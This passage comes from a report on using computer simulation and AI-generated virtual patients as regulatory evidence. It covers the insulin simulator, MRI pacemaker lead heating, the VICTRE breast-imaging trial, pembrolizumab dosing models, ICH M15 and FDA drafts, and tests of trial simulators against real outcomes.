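Insulin reduces the first term and increases the third. At each step, a simulated sensor passes a reading with realistic errors to the algorithm, which sets a dose. A simulated pump delivers the dose, and the equations give the next glucose level. The original version had 300 virtual patients, divided equally between children, adolescents and adults. Each patient is a set of values for characteristics such as weight and insulin sensitivity, which the developers drew from distributions describing real patients. *Diabetes Technology* reports that simulating one day for one patient takes under two seconds, so a one-day test on all 300 takes about ten minutes.

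The underlying model came from meal tests in 204 people without diabetes. Tracers distinguished between glucose from food and glucose released by the liver, so the developers did not have to infer the physiology from glucose readings alone. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes how the model was adapted to type 1 diabetes and how the virtual patients' responses were compared with data from real patients.

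The FDA accepted the simulator for deciding whether an algorithm was safe enough to try on people, but human trials still had to follow. In one of the first of these trials, Kovatchev, Cobelli and colleagues (2010) took an algorithm designed entirely in simulation and tested it on 20 adults in hospital. Episodes of low glucose at night fell from 23 under the patients' usual pump treatment to 5 under the algorithm. Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) later reported a six-month randomised trial of 168 people using a system that grew out of the Virginia work. The treated group's share of time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71%, while the control group's stayed at 59%.

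These results support the decision to skip animal testing, but they don't show that the simulator was accurate in every respect. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* points out that the 2008 and 2013 versions left out changes in insulin sensitivity over the day. Unlike a real patient, a virtual patient who ate the same meal at breakfast and dinner had the same glucose curve after both. The early versions also left out the rise in glucose that many patients have before dawn, so an algorithm tuned on them could have looked better overnight than it was. The developers added both effects in 2017, using new tracer studies.

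Other uses of the simulator have needed new data too. *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* compared two long-acting insulins on the virtual patients, but its researchers first had to model how degludec enters the blood, using records of people who had taken repeated doses. *Diabetes Technology* also warns that good performance in simulation does not guarantee good performance in patients. The simulator is best at ruling out bad algorithms and testing dangerous situations. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* gives examples of such situations from a similar simulator in Cambridge, including sensor failures, large calibration errors and meals the patient forgets to announce.

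### Pacemaker leads in MRI scanners

For decades doctors avoided giving MRI scans to people with pacemakers. A scanner's radio waves can drive a current along the metal lead that connects the pacemaker to the heart. The current leaves through the lead's bare tip, which rests against heart muscle, and can heat the muscle there. How much the muscle heats depends on the lead's design, its path through the chest, and the patient's size and position in the scanner.

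Engineers calculate it in two parts. On the bench, they measure how strongly an electric field at each point along the lead heats the tip. Then they simulate the scanner's field inside detailed models of the human body. Park, Kamondetdacha and Nyenhuis (2007) showed how to combine the two:

heating at the tip ∝ |∫ S(z) × E(z) dz|²

E(z) is the simulated field along the lead at position z, and S(z) is the measured sensitivity there. Both have a size and a phase, so contributions from different parts of the lead can add up or cancel. If each half of a lead contributes one unit, the heating is (1 + 1)² = 4 when the halves are in phase and (1 − 1)² = 0 when they are in opposite phase. The same lead can therefore be harmless along one path and hot along another. To check the calculation, engineers place leads along known paths in a tank of gel with tissue-like electrical properties and measure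 the temperature in a real scanner.

In February 2011 the FDA approved Medtronic's Revo MRI, the first pacemaker system in the United States designed for use in a scanner. The evidence included computer modelling, bench and animal tests, and a randomised trial. In the trial, Wilkoff, Bello and colleagues (2011) assigned 258 patients with the system to have an MRI scan and 206 to have none, and found no complications from the scans.

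The trial alone could not have shown that the system was safe. Even if all 258 patients had been scanned, zero complications would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2% (three divided by the number of patients, a standard approximation for the upper 95% confidence limit). The dangerous combinations of path, body and position are rare, and investigators could not ethically seek them out in volunteers. They can, however, simulate thousands of combinations and look for the worst.

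For the same reason, the trial was a weak test of the model. Russo, Costa and colleagues (2017) later followed 1,500 scans of patients whose pacemakers or defibrillators were not designed for MRI, and saw no lead failures and no deaths during the scans. If most patients with ordinary leads come to no harm, a few hundred safe scans with a lead designed for MRI cannot show whether the model correctly predicts the rare cases in which a lead overheats. The measurements in gel are better evidence on that question. The FDA was also cautious at first and did not allow scans centred on the chest in its 2011 approval. A later Medtronic system did not have that restriction, and Gimbel, Bello and colleagues (2013) found no scan-related complications in a randomised trial of it with 263 patients.

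### VICTRE, a simulated trial of breast imaging

FDA scientists simulated an entire trial to address a question that a human trial had already answered. *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography* (Badano, Graff and colleagues, 2018) compared mammography, which produces a flat X-ray image of the breast, with tomosynthesis, which combines X-ray images from several angles into a stack of slices. Siemens had applied for approval of tomosynthesis as a replacement for mammography, based on a human study that took about four years. In that study, 31 radiologists read both kinds of image from several hundred women, each of whom received two doses of radiation.

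The simulated trial, VICTRE, had 2,986 virtual patients. A program generated each breast from fat, glandular tissue, ducts and blood vessels, and compressed it as a scanner would. The researchers inserted tumour-like masses or clusters of tiny calcium deposits into about two thirds of the breasts, then traced X-rays through them using the known physics of the scanner. Thirty computational readers, trained on separate simulated cases, judged whether a lesion was present. The main computations took about two weeks.

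During development, the team adjusted the lesions until the readers' performance on mammography was comparable to published values. They did not analyse tomosynthesis performance until the models were fixed. Otherwise, they could have tuned the simulation, even unintentionally, to favour the result they already knew.

Accuracy here is the probability that a reader finds a randomly chosen case with a lesion more suspicious than one without a lesion, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

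| Trial and lesion type | Mammography | Tomosynthesis | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, all lesions | 0.901 | 0.960 | +0.059 |
| Human, all lesions | 0.818 | 0.861 | +0.043 |
| Simulated, masses | 0.830 | 0.921 | +0.090 |
| Human, masses | 0.858 | 0.923 | +0.065 |
| Simulated, calcium deposits | 0.971 | 0.998 | +0.027 |
| Human, calcium deposits | 0.796 | 0.749 | −0.047 |

The overall gains agree well, differing by less than one standard error. The results by lesion type agree less well than Badano and colleagues suggest. They call these results consistent because tomosynthesis helped more with masses than with calcium deposits in both trials, but for calcium deposits the simulated trial showed a gain and the human trial showed a loss of 0.047. The gap of 0.074 is about 2.3 times its standard error. Chance may still explain the disagreement, because the human trial had only 29 such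 lesions and its loss was not statistically significant.

The readers' task may also explain some of it. *In silico imaging clinical trials* explains that the computational readers knew in advance the lesion's shape and where it would be if present. A radiologist has to search for it, and a cluster of specks spread over several slices can be harder to notice than one on a flat image. The simulated lesions were also less varied. Every mass was about 5 millimetres across, while about three quarters of the lesions in the human study were at least 10 millimetres.

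No approval depended on VICTRE, so it is a regulator's demonstration rather than a strict precedent. The team published all its code and data, so other researchers can look for faults. In 2024, *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* noted that a trial of more than 100,000 patients was still comparing the two technologies. That trial counts advanced cancers, a health outcome that a simulation of lesion detection does not address.

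### Pembrolizumab every six weeks

Patients on the cancer drug pembrolizumab used to receive 200 milligrams every three weeks. Its maker, Merck, wanted to offer 400 milligrams every six weeks, which would halve hospital visits. A conventional trial would have had to show that the new schedule worked about as well in each of the many cancers the drug treats. Merck instead modelled the drug's concentration in the blood, as Lala, Li and colleagues (2020) describe in *A six-weekly dosing schedule for pembrolizumab in patients with cancer*.

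A simplified version of the calculation shows the reasoning. Assume that the drug spreads through 6 litres of fluid and that half of it disappears every 22 days, close to the values on the US label. After a dose D, the concentration falls by a fixed proportion each day. Once repeated doses at an interval T have built up to a steady pattern:

peak = (D / 6) / (1 − e^(−kT))

trough = peak × e^(−kT), where k = ln 2 / 22 per day

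For a patient weighing 70 kilograms, the concentrations in milligrams per litre are:

| Schedule | Peak | Trough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mg/kg every 3 weeks | 48 | 25 |
| 200 mg every 3 weeks | 69 | 36 |
| 400 mg every 6 weeks | 91 | 24 |
| 10 mg/kg every 2 weeks | 327 | 210 |

The new schedule gives the same average concentration as the standard one, but a higher peak and a trough about a third lower. The lower trough could make the drug less effective, and the higher peak could make it more toxic. But patients in trials had already had troughs about as low, on 2 milligrams per kilogram every three weeks, and far higher peaks, on the highest dose tested. Robert, Ribas and colleagues (2014) randomised people with melanoma to 2 or 10 milligrams per kilogram every three weeks and found a response rate of 26% at each dose. If a fivefold change in dose makes so little difference, a modestly lower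 trough should not matter much either.

The European Commission approved the six-week dosing schedule for pembrolizumab in 2019, based on the modelling. The FDA refused it in February 2020, and Merck's announcement of the refusal did not give the agency's reasons. In April 2020 the FDA reversed its decision and granted accelerated approval for the drug's adult uses. By then Merck had interim results from KEYNOTE-555, a study in which people with advanced melanoma took the drug every six weeks. Blood concentrations matched the model's predictions, and 17 of the first 44 patients (39%) responded. The approval also came in the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, when reducing hospital visits had an added benefit.

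In the final results, 51 of 101 patients (50%) responded. No patients in that group took the drug every three weeks, so the response rate is reassuring but does not measure the difference between the schedules. The blood concentrations test the model more directly because they are what it predicted. Later editions of the US label limited the schedule's accelerated approval to two lymphomas.

The FDA has also approved new dosing schedules for other cancer drugs based on similar modelling. In 2018 it approved giving nivolumab every four weeks instead of every two. In 2021 it approved giving cetuximab every two weeks, with published studies and health records as supporting evidence.

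### The rule of September 2026

On 21 September 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a rule that replaces "animal tests" and "animal studies" with "nonclinical tests" and "nonclinical studies" in its regulations for drugs and biological products. Nexithon Technologies' *FDA Renamed 'Animal' Out of the Rulebook. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) reports that the change affects five parts of the Code of Federal Regulations and that the new definition explicitly includes computer modelling.

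As of early December 2026, the rule has not taken effect. The FDA issued it as a "direct final rule", a shortcut for changes that an agency expects to be uncontroversial. The public can comment until 7 December and the earliest effective date is 4 February 2027, according to *FDA Wants to Drop “Animal” from Its Rules. Let’s Lock It In* (2026), an article by Rise for Animals, which campaigns against animal testing. Bureaucracy Times' *FDA Updates Animal Testing Rules* (2026) explains that if the agency receives significant objections, it will withdraw the rule and start the ordinary process, for which it has already published a matching proposal.

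According to the FDA's announcement, the rule does not "change evidentiary standards", and developers may still use animals. The rule also gives companies no new right, because Congress had already made the same change of wording in the underlying law in 2022. The House and Senate have passed different versions of a bill that would require the agency to update its regulations within a year of enactment. The House version, *FDA Modernization Act 3.0* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), also concerns only nonclinical testing.

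A computer model that replaces an animal study under this rule would help decide whether a drug is safe enough to try on people. US law separately requires "adequate and well-controlled investigations" to prove that the drug works, so the rule gives a sponsor no new argument for a generated control arm. The rule also does not apply to devices (Nexithon Technologies, *The FDA Made Simulation Admissible. The Hard Part Is Whose Simulation Counts*, 2026), so it would not have affected the insulin simulator or the pacemaker leads.

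### What the accepted cases have in common

In the three cases that led to a regulatory decision, much of the model's structure came from knowledge that did not depend on the data at hand. Glucose that enters the blood has to go somewhere, the same equations describe radio waves in every body, and a larger dose of an antibody takes a predictable time to clear. This knowledge justifies using such a model somewhat beyond its data. Merck, for example, had no patients on the six-week schedule when it made its first predictions, but the drug's clearance does not depend on the dosing schedule.

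The questions were also narrow. Randomised trials had already established that pembrolizumab works, and Merck used its model only to predict whether concentrations on a new schedule would stay close to a range known to be effective. The insulin simulator had to identify algorithms that were unsafe to try, and a human trial would soon expose a mistake. In each case someone could check the prediction against measurements that had not gone into the model, such as temperatures in a tank of gel or concentrations in patients' blood.

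In all three cases, human data accompanied or followed the modelling. The diabetes trials showed that the algorithms worked in patients, while the pacemaker trials were too small to test the model's most important predictions. The sample of cases is also biased, because successful models become famous and companies have little reason to publicise models that a regulator rejected. The features these cases share are plausible reasons for their success, but a few well-known cases cannot prove that those features are enough.

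### How far the precedents support a generated control arm

A generated control arm for efficacy lacks most of these advantages. For most diseases, no equation gives the rate at which an untreated patient will get worse. The generator has to learn that rate from past patients, who may differ from those in the trial. The question is also broad, because the control mean depends on everything that affects the outcome apart from the drug.

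VICTRE provides a useful illustration. Its simulated readers were too accurate with both kinds of image, by 0.08 for mammography and 0.10 for tomosynthesis. Most of that error cancelled when the team subtracted one simulated result from the other, much as a model's constant error cancels in covariate adjustment. Now suppose that Siemens had tested only tomosynthesis on women and had used VICTRE's simulated mammography as the control arm:

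0.861 (human tomosynthesis) − 0.901 (simulated mammography) = −0.040

With VICTRE's simulated mammography results as the control arm, the better technology would have looked worse by about two standard errors, although the true difference in the human study was +0.043. The physics in VICTRE was excellent, the team had adjusted the lesions to give realistic mammography results, and its estimate of the difference between technologies was good. It would still have failed as a control arm because comparing a real group with a simulated one requires accurate absolute results. A sponsor could match the simulated readers' task more closely to radiologists' work, but would need human mammography results to know whether it had succeeded.

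The FDA's decision on pembrolizumab is the closest precedent for efficacy, because it allowed a dosing schedule whose benefit nobody had measured in most of the cancers concerned. But the model extended an already established effect to a new schedule, while a generated control arm has to help establish the effect itself.

The consequences of a mistake also come at a different stage. A faulty algorithm that passed the insulin simulator would first have been used on patients in a hospital, where staff monitored their glucose. A control arm in a drug's main trial is often the last check before approval. Once the drug is on sale, a randomised trial may recruit slowly, as the breast cancer transplant trials did, so an error may go uncorrected for years.

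Regulators have accepted related methods. The European Medicines Agency qualified PROCOVA for trials that keep their randomised controls, and the approvals of cerliponase alfa and onasemnogene abeparvovec relied on data from real untreated patients. Neither is a precedent for using AI-generated patients as the main comparison.

Some new products combine both kinds of model. The British company adsilico, which raised £10 million in October 2026, uses generative AI to create hearts and blood vessels from anonymised scans, then simulates the physics of an implant inside each one. The precedents support the physics simulation much better than the AI-generated anatomy. If the generator leaves out an unusual anatomy, the simulations won't show whether the implant would fail in patients who have it, however accurate the physics is.

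## What do current rules require of a model used as evidence?

Regulators judged each simulation in the previous section case by case. They now share a procedure for doing so, the M15 guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on technical standards. Under M15, sponsors should explain a model's role, rate its risk and check it in proportion to that risk, but M15 sets no score the model must reach. Separate rules apply to AI and to controls from outside a trial, and several are still drafts.

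### How M15 works

ICH's regulatory members adopted the M15 guideline on 29 January 2026. FDA published its edition, *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), in June. It is explicitly non-binding and uses "should" to mean that something is recommended. EMA's edition, *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026), took effect on 23 July. Both editions cover any computational model that produces evidence about a drug, from equations for how the body clears it to machine learning.

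The sponsor first states the question of interest, which can be broader than the model's task. For example, the question might be whether a drug prolongs life, while the model might predict only how long patients would survive without it. The sponsor then defines the context of use, which describes the model's role and scope, the data behind it, and any other evidence that will help answer the question.

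The next step is to rate model influence and the consequence of a wrong decision as low, medium or high, with reasons for each rating. Model influence is the weight that the model's output will carry relative to the other evidence. It is generally high when the output is the only support for a decision. The consequence rating considers how severe the harm from a wrong decision would be and how likely that harm is.

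Together, these ratings determine the model risk. If both are low, the risk is low, and if both are high, the risk is high, but no fixed rule covers unequal ratings. In that case, the more influential rating may determine the risk, and the sponsor has to explain why. Risk is assessed for each use of the model, so the same generator could be low-risk for planning a trial and high-risk for replacing its controls.

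Sponsors also rate model impact, which is how far the proposal departs from what regulators normally expect for that question. A familiar dose calculation would rate low even if the decision depended entirely on it. A high rating is a reason to talk to the regulator early.

Finally, the sponsor sets technical criteria that the model and its output must meet. These should suit the question and be stricter when the risk is higher. M15 recommends writing them into an analysis plan before anyone opens the data or runs the analysis, as appropriate.

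### The assessment table for a generated control arm

All these answers go into a standard assessment table. Suppose a sponsor has a drug for an advanced cancer and tests it in a single-arm trial of 150 patients. It trains a generator on 2,000 past patients who had chemotherapy, then compares one-year survival in the trial with survival among generated patients. The sponsor expects 55% to survive on the drug and 40% on chemotherapy. The table might look like this:

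| Item | Entry | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Do more patients survive for a year on the drug than would have survived on chemotherapy? | |
| Context of use | The generator supplies the survival rate on chemotherapy. There are no randomised controls and no other comparison. | |
| Model influence | The control figure comes from the model alone. | High |
| Consequence of wrong decision | Patients could give up chemotherapy for a drug that does not work, and die sooner. | High |
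| Model risk | Influence and consequence are both high. | High |
| Model impact | Regulators normally expect a randomised comparison for survival. | High |
| Technical criteria | The generator must predict one-year survival in the chemotherapy arms of trials it has not seen, within a margin fixed in advance. | |
| Appropriateness | Chemotherapy for this cancer has not changed since the past patients had it, and their records contain the main predictors of survival. | |

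Two more rows stay empty until the analysis is complete. One summarises how the model performed against the criteria, and the other records whether its output counts as evidence. The sponsor makes that judgment about its own model, through a team of specialists from the relevant fields, before the regulator's review.

The drug's effect can't be judged from the survival rate of the 150 treated patients without another rate to compare it with. This supports calling the model's influence high, though a sponsor might argue that it is only medium because the patients are real and their results are evidence too. A medium rating might not help the sponsor, since the high consequence could still make the risk high.

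The consequence rating is more debatable. In the example, the drug would replace chemotherapy that keeps some people alive. A sponsor could defend a rating of medium if patients had already tried every effective treatment, because a useless drug would then not displace anything that worked.

### What the sponsor then has to check

Under M15, sponsors should document how they verified the code, equations and calculations, and use a computer system that gives reproducible and traceable results. They should also submit the data, scripts and other relevant files, or keep them available for regulators to inspect. For the cancer drug, these files would include the code that cleans the past records, trains the generator, draws the patients and compares survival. They would presumably also include the trained generator, because a reviewer could not reproduce the control arm without it.

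EMA's text distinguishes validation from applicability, which means whether the model and its data are adequate for the intended use. The generator might reproduce survival among its 2,000 past patients almost perfectly and still be unsuitable, for example if everyone in the trial has a mutation that doctors rarely tested for when those patients had chemotherapy.

Under both headings, sponsors should justify their choice of data, explain what they left out and assess the possible bias. They should also state their assumptions, consider alternatives, and test how much the result depends on those assumptions. M15 specifically warns about overfitting in machine learning, and it prioritizes performance measures that relate to the question of interest. The cancer sponsor should therefore report the error in one-year survival, because a fidelity score averaged over 20 columns would be weak support.

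M15 encourages external validation, meaning a test on independent data, and says it "in some cases can be essential" but doesn't list those cases. External validation would surely be essential when a model provides the only comparison for a survival claim.

Verification would not expose a specification error, such as the faulty choice of time zero described earlier. The sponsor would have to catch it when assessing the data for bias, but M15 has no checklist of biases and does not mention time zero. M15 defines user-generated code as instructions written by the user of a programming language, and it gives no separate advice for code written by an AI modeller.

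### How close is close enough?

The largest gap in the example's table is the margin, which the sponsor has to choose. If the sponsor treats the generated survival rate as exact, the standard error of the comparison comes only from the 150 treated patients:

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 150) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points

Suppose that the drug is no better than chemotherapy and that the generated patients survive less often than real ones would. The chance that the drug appears significantly beneficial is then approximately:

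| Error in generated one-year survival | Useless drug looks beneficial |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| 2 points too low | 7% |
| 5 points too low | 24% |
| 10 points too low | 71% |

One sponsor could set a margin of 2 points and another a margin of 10, and both could complete every row of the table. They would have to give reasons, and M15 encourages sponsors to agree on criteria with regulators beforehand, so regulators might reject the 10-point margin at the first meeting. But that depends on which officials are at the meeting. uniQure believed it had reached such an understanding with regulators about its registry controls, but within a year that understanding no longer held.

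The number of real patients in the test matters too. If the generator's prediction exactly matched survival in a chemotherapy arm of 100 people, the 95% interval for its error would still extend about 10 points either way. Narrowing that to 5 points takes about 370 people:

0.4 × 0.6 × (1.96 / 0.05)² ≈ 369

Validation data should preferably come from several trials, because a generator that is accurate for one hospital network can be inaccurate for another. M15 does not specify how many patients or trials are needed.

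### An engineering standard for physical models

Much of this procedure comes from V&V 40, a standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published in 2018 for computer models of medical devices. A footnote in M15 credits it for some of the framework's concepts. Under V&V 40, engineers rate model risk in the same way, then use that rating to decide how thoroughly to assess a list of credibility factors. These include numerical error, the quality of the measurements used for comparison, and how closely the test conditions resemble the intended use.

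These checks suit a model of a pacemaker lead, because engineers can divide the simulated body into smaller cells to see whether the calculated heating changes, and can compare the result with the gel measurements described earlier. A model that generates synthetic cancer patients has no equation that a finer grid would solve more accurately, and nobody can recreate an untreated population in a laboratory. The method for rating risk therefore carries over easily to AI, but many of the methods for measuring error do not.

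The FDA's device guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, also excludes standalone machine learning. Finalized in November 2023, it builds on V&V 40. It would apply to a physics simulation of a heart valve, but not to an AI model that only predicted how patients with the valve would fare. Still, population-based validation, one kind of evidence the guidance describes, would suit a generated control arm well. The sponsor compares the distribution of simulated results with that of a clinical dataset, without matching individuals.

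### The FDA's draft on AI

FDA's main text on AI for drugs is *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, a draft published in January 2025. It describes seven steps for the sponsor. The sponsor defines the question of interest, defines the context of use and assesses the model risk. It then writes a plan for establishing the model's credibility, carries out the plan, documents the results and any deviations, and decides whether the model is adequate.

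The draft has two worked examples. In one, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model's output alone determines which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital for 24 hours. Influence and consequence are both high, so the risk is high. In the other, an AI system inspects images of vials to check that they contain the right volume of a drug. A mistake would be serious, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch, so the model's influence is low and its risk is medium.

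Both examples end at the third step. The FDA explains that the right evidence depends on details of a development programme that a hypothetical case cannot capture. It has therefore given sponsors an example of a high-risk model without showing what evidence would be enough for it.

The fourth step has a long list of things to describe, including the training data, the model's design, its limitations and the quality control of its code. The test data should be independent of the development data, for instance by coming from another trial or health system, and the sponsor should justify any overlap. The SORAML re-run described earlier may not have used independent data. The FDA also warns of data drift, in which new patients differ from the historical patients the model learned from.

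The performance measures the FDA suggests are less helpful for a control arm. They include sensitivity, specificity and the area under the ROC curve, which describe how well a model sorts individuals into groups, such as those who will die within a year and those who will not. None of them measures the error in the predicted survival of the whole group, but they are only examples, so a sponsor could report that error instead. The FDA wants a confidence interval with any measure.

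If the evidence is inadequate, the sponsor can test the model more rigorously, add data, introduce safeguards, change the modelling approach or give up the proposed use. It can also reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence, as the manufacturer does by sampling vials. For the cancer drug, the obvious addition is a group of patients randomised to chemotherapy.

The draft seems to cover an AI modeller, but these steps are hard to apply to one. The draft excludes AI used for "operational efficiencies", such as drafting a submission, as long as it does not affect the reliability of a study's results. An AI system that writes the analysis code clearly does affect it. But the recommended evidence suits a trained model that makes the same kind of prediction many times, and an AI modeller may write a different program for every trial.

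The FDA and the European Medicines Agency have also agreed on ten principles for using AI to generate evidence about drugs, which the FDA (2026) announced on 14 January. *FDA与EMA联合发布《人用药品和生物制品研发中人工智能良好实践指导原则》解读*, a commentary by 张, 李 and 付 (2026), identifies five themes in the principles: balancing risk and benefit, managing a model throughout its life, traceability, cooperation between disciplines, and validation. The principles give the two agencies a common approach, but they are too general to determine whether a particular control arm is acceptable.

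### Rules on controls from outside the trial

A sponsor could satisfy M15 and still fail, because older rules govern whether an outside comparison can prove that a drug works. US law requires adequate and well-controlled studies. FDA regulations allow historical controls in these studies, but usually only in special circumstances, such as diseases with high and predictable mortality or drugs whose effect is self-evident. The regulations describe a historical control as a comparison with documented past experience in comparable patients. Generated patients have no past experience, so the cancer sponsor's case would have to rest on the 2,000 real patients whose data were used to generate them.

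ICH's guideline on choosing control groups, E10, has applied in Europe and the United States for about 25 years. It restricts external controls to cases where the drug's effect is dramatic and the usual course of the disease is highly predictable. Cerliponase alfa came close to meeting both conditions, but a rise in one-year survival from 40% to 55% is too small to count as dramatic.

The FDA's February 2023 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Design and Conduct of Externally Controlled Trials for Drug and Biological Products*, covers comparison groups of real patients. It advises sponsors to choose the controls and specify the analysis before the trial starts, and warns that in many situations an externally controlled trial is unlikely to give credible evidence of effectiveness. The agency also expects access to patient-level data. For a generated control arm, that should mean the records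 used to train the model, since a sponsor can generate any number of synthetic ones.

Neither this draft nor the one on AI had become final by 20 October 2026, according to the FDA's list of guidance issued since 12 January. The FDA's January draft on Bayesian methods, discussed earlier, is not final either. On 24 June the agency added a draft, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*, but such guidance cannot change the regulation on historical controls, even when final. Another draft from the same day covers a much narrower use of simulation, choosing the first dose of a drug to give to people.

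In a 2024 reflection paper, the European Medicines Agency treats a single-arm trial as a departure from the standard, which the sponsor must justify if the trial is its main evidence. The trial should measure an outcome that would not occur without treatment. Most kinds of tumour rarely shrink on their own, so a high response rate is informative without a control group. Survival is much harder to interpret because it depends heavily on which patients joined the trial. This advice mainly helps sponsors avoid needing a control arm and offers little to those that want to generate one.

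### Did China endorse virtual patients?

*AI医生”卖不出去，“AI患者”却已经被标到了260多万*, a September 2026 article on the Chinese business site 第一财经, reported that China had gone further. According to the article, the drug regulator and three other authorities explicitly encouraged the use of virtual patients in June, five days after the FDA issued M15. An AI developer quoted in the article said this was the main reason for a surge in orders, and a hospital in Shandong announced plans to spend 2.625 million yuan on a system for virtual trials.

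The article does not name the document, but the details match China's revised rules on good clinical practice. Wang and Gao report in *Navigating the New GCP* (2026) that the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) and three other agencies issued the rules on 8 June, and that they took effect on 1 September. The official text, NMPA's *Good Clinical Practice for Drug Clinical Trials (Revised 2026)* (2026), does not mention virtual patients or digital twins. Article 13 only requires new technologies and methods to meet ethical, scientific and legal requirements. NMPA explains in its *Question and Answer Document on Good Clinical Practice for Drug Clinical Trials* (2026) that the clause supports new methods by defining the boundaries for their use.

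The neurologist Wang Yongjun, who heads Beijing Tiantan Hospital, said in July that China had no regulations on virtual trials yet but would have them soon (杨, 2026, *王拥军院士：药物研发正从“动物模型”转向“人体数据”新范式*). The article in 第一财经 quotes an industry veteran who considers it unclear how much trial evidence digital twins may replace and expects companies to use them mostly in very early research.

In September, ten Chinese government bodies included "computational medicine" in a five-year plan for the pharmaceutical sector, according to 吴 (2026), in *1亿美元完成新药研发？*. That may bring investment, but an industrial plan does not set a standard of evidence for approving drugs.

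### Generated patients and numerical pass marks

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | AI-generated patients | Numerical pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMA edition of M15 | In force | Within scope, not named | None |
| FDA guidance on device models | Final | Outside scope if machine learning stands alone | None |
| FDA guidance on AI | Draft | Within scope, not named | None |
| FDA guidance on externally controlled trials | Draft | Not named | None |
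| NMPA rules on clinical practice | In force | Not named | None |

M15 applies to generated patients because it lists AI among its methods. The FDA's AI draft applies because it covers any AI model that produces data to support a decision about a drug's effectiveness. Neither has a rule on how to count generated patients in a statistical test. If a sponsor trained a generator on 50 controls and analysed its output as 500 patients, the sponsor would have to recognise the mistake from the general advice on uncertainty, or a reviewer would have to notice it.

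Regulators do set numerical thresholds when the same question recurs. A generic drug normally counts as equivalent to the original if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of their blood levels lies between 80% and 125%. The questions that models are used to answer vary much more, so a single margin for every model would make little sense. An error of 5 percentage points could ruin the comparison for the cancer drug but would hardly matter for a drug that raised survival from 10% to 80%.

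Regulators could still prescribe how to calculate the margin, for example from the false-positive rate they are willing to accept. If they accepted 5% in the cancer example instead of the usual 2.5%, the generated survival rate could be at most about 1.3 points too low. Even if the generator's prediction matched the real survival rate exactly, the sponsor, which trained the generator on 2,000 patients, would need about 5,800 independent control patients to show with 95% confidence that the error was no larger than that.

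## How can a trial simulator be tested against real trials?

M15 encourages sponsors to test a model on independent data but leaves the choice of data to them. The choice matters because a simulator can pass one test easily and fail another. The table lists the usual tests from weakest to strongest. They differ mainly in how much information about the results could have reached the developers or the model beforehand.

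| Test | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Fit to the training data | Overfitting, since a program that memorised every patient would score perfectly |
| Held-out patients from the same dataset | Faults that affect the whole dataset, such as outdated care or a badly chosen time zero |
| Held-out trials | Changes in care since those trials, and tuning by developers who know the results |
| Later trials | Tuning, if the results are already public, and language models that have read them |
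| Predictions sealed before a trial reports | Lucky guesses, if there are few predictions, and failures that nobody publishes |

In a held-out patient test, developers might train a model on 80% of a registry's patients and test it on the other 20%. Both groups come from the same clinics and years, so a model trained on an outdated registry could pass with almost no error. Held-out trials are a harder test because they have their own entry criteria, staff and follow-up.

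Cohen, Giffith and Estevez (2026), in *Digital twin models for counterfactual prediction in NSCLC*, ran a test of this kind for Flatiron Health, a company that compiles cancer records. They trained models on lung cancer patients who had chemotherapy between 2011 and 2016, then predicted survival in two trials. Both trials began recruiting in 2015 or 2016, so care had changed little between the training data and the trials. Predicted and actual survival differed by less than 5% on average. If that means percentage points, the predictions may not be close enough. In the previous section's example of a 150-patient trial, an error of 5 points gave a useless drug a 24% chance of looking beneficial. Cohen and colleagues propose a safer use of the models, to shrink randomised trials by 9% to 21%.

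No test can show what would have happened to a treated patient without the drug, so *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026) bases a simulated outcome's credibility on how well the simulator reproduces observable outcomes.

### A simulator overtaken by better care

The UKPDS Outcomes Model simulates complications and deaths in people with type 2 diabetes. Its developers built it from a British study that recruited patients between 1977 and 1991, and it matched that study's 25-year outcomes well. *Performance of the UK Prospective Diabetes Study Outcomes Model 2* (Keng, Leal and colleagues, 2022) tested it on 14,569 participants in ASCEND, a British trial that followed people from 2005 to 2017. The model predicted that 7.5% would die of cardiovascular disease within seven years, but 2.0% did. It predicted heart attacks in 6.9%, but 2.8% had one. Better treatment probably explains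 much of the overprediction. Three quarters of the ASCEND participants took statins, which were not on sale when the original study began.

The model still ranked people fairly well. In about 70% of pairs, it assigned the higher risk of cardiovascular death to the right person, but its average predicted risk was almost four times too high. A test of ranking alone would have missed this overestimate, which is the error that matters most for a control arm.

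Coleman, Adler and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the risk of cardiovascular outcomes and all‐cause mortality*, tested the same model on two international trials of diabetes drugs, EXSCEL and TECOS:

| Trial and outcome | Drug, observed | Placebo, observed | Placebo, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXSCEL, cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke | 11.4% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| TECOS, death from any cause | 7.5% | 7.3% | 15.5% |

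With simulated controls, the EXSCEL drug would appear to cause heart attacks and strokes, and the TECOS drug would appear to halve mortality. These errors are in opposite directions, so no single correction would fix both. The researchers also updated the model each year with participants' measured weight, blood pressure and other values, which would not be available for a prediction made at the start of a trial.

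Coleman and colleagues conclude that the model simulated relative risks accurately. But a model that always predicted no effect would have done about as well, because the drugs had little effect on most outcomes and every simulated relative risk was between 0.94 and 1.00.

### Hiding the drug from the simulator

Koyun tested whether a simulator uses information about the drug by comparing its predictions with and without that information. The benchmark described earlier contains 9,996 contrasts, or differences between arms on a trial's main outcome, from 7,207 registered trials. The main test used 878 contrasts with yes-or-no outcomes, from 655 trials that posted results in 2023 or later.

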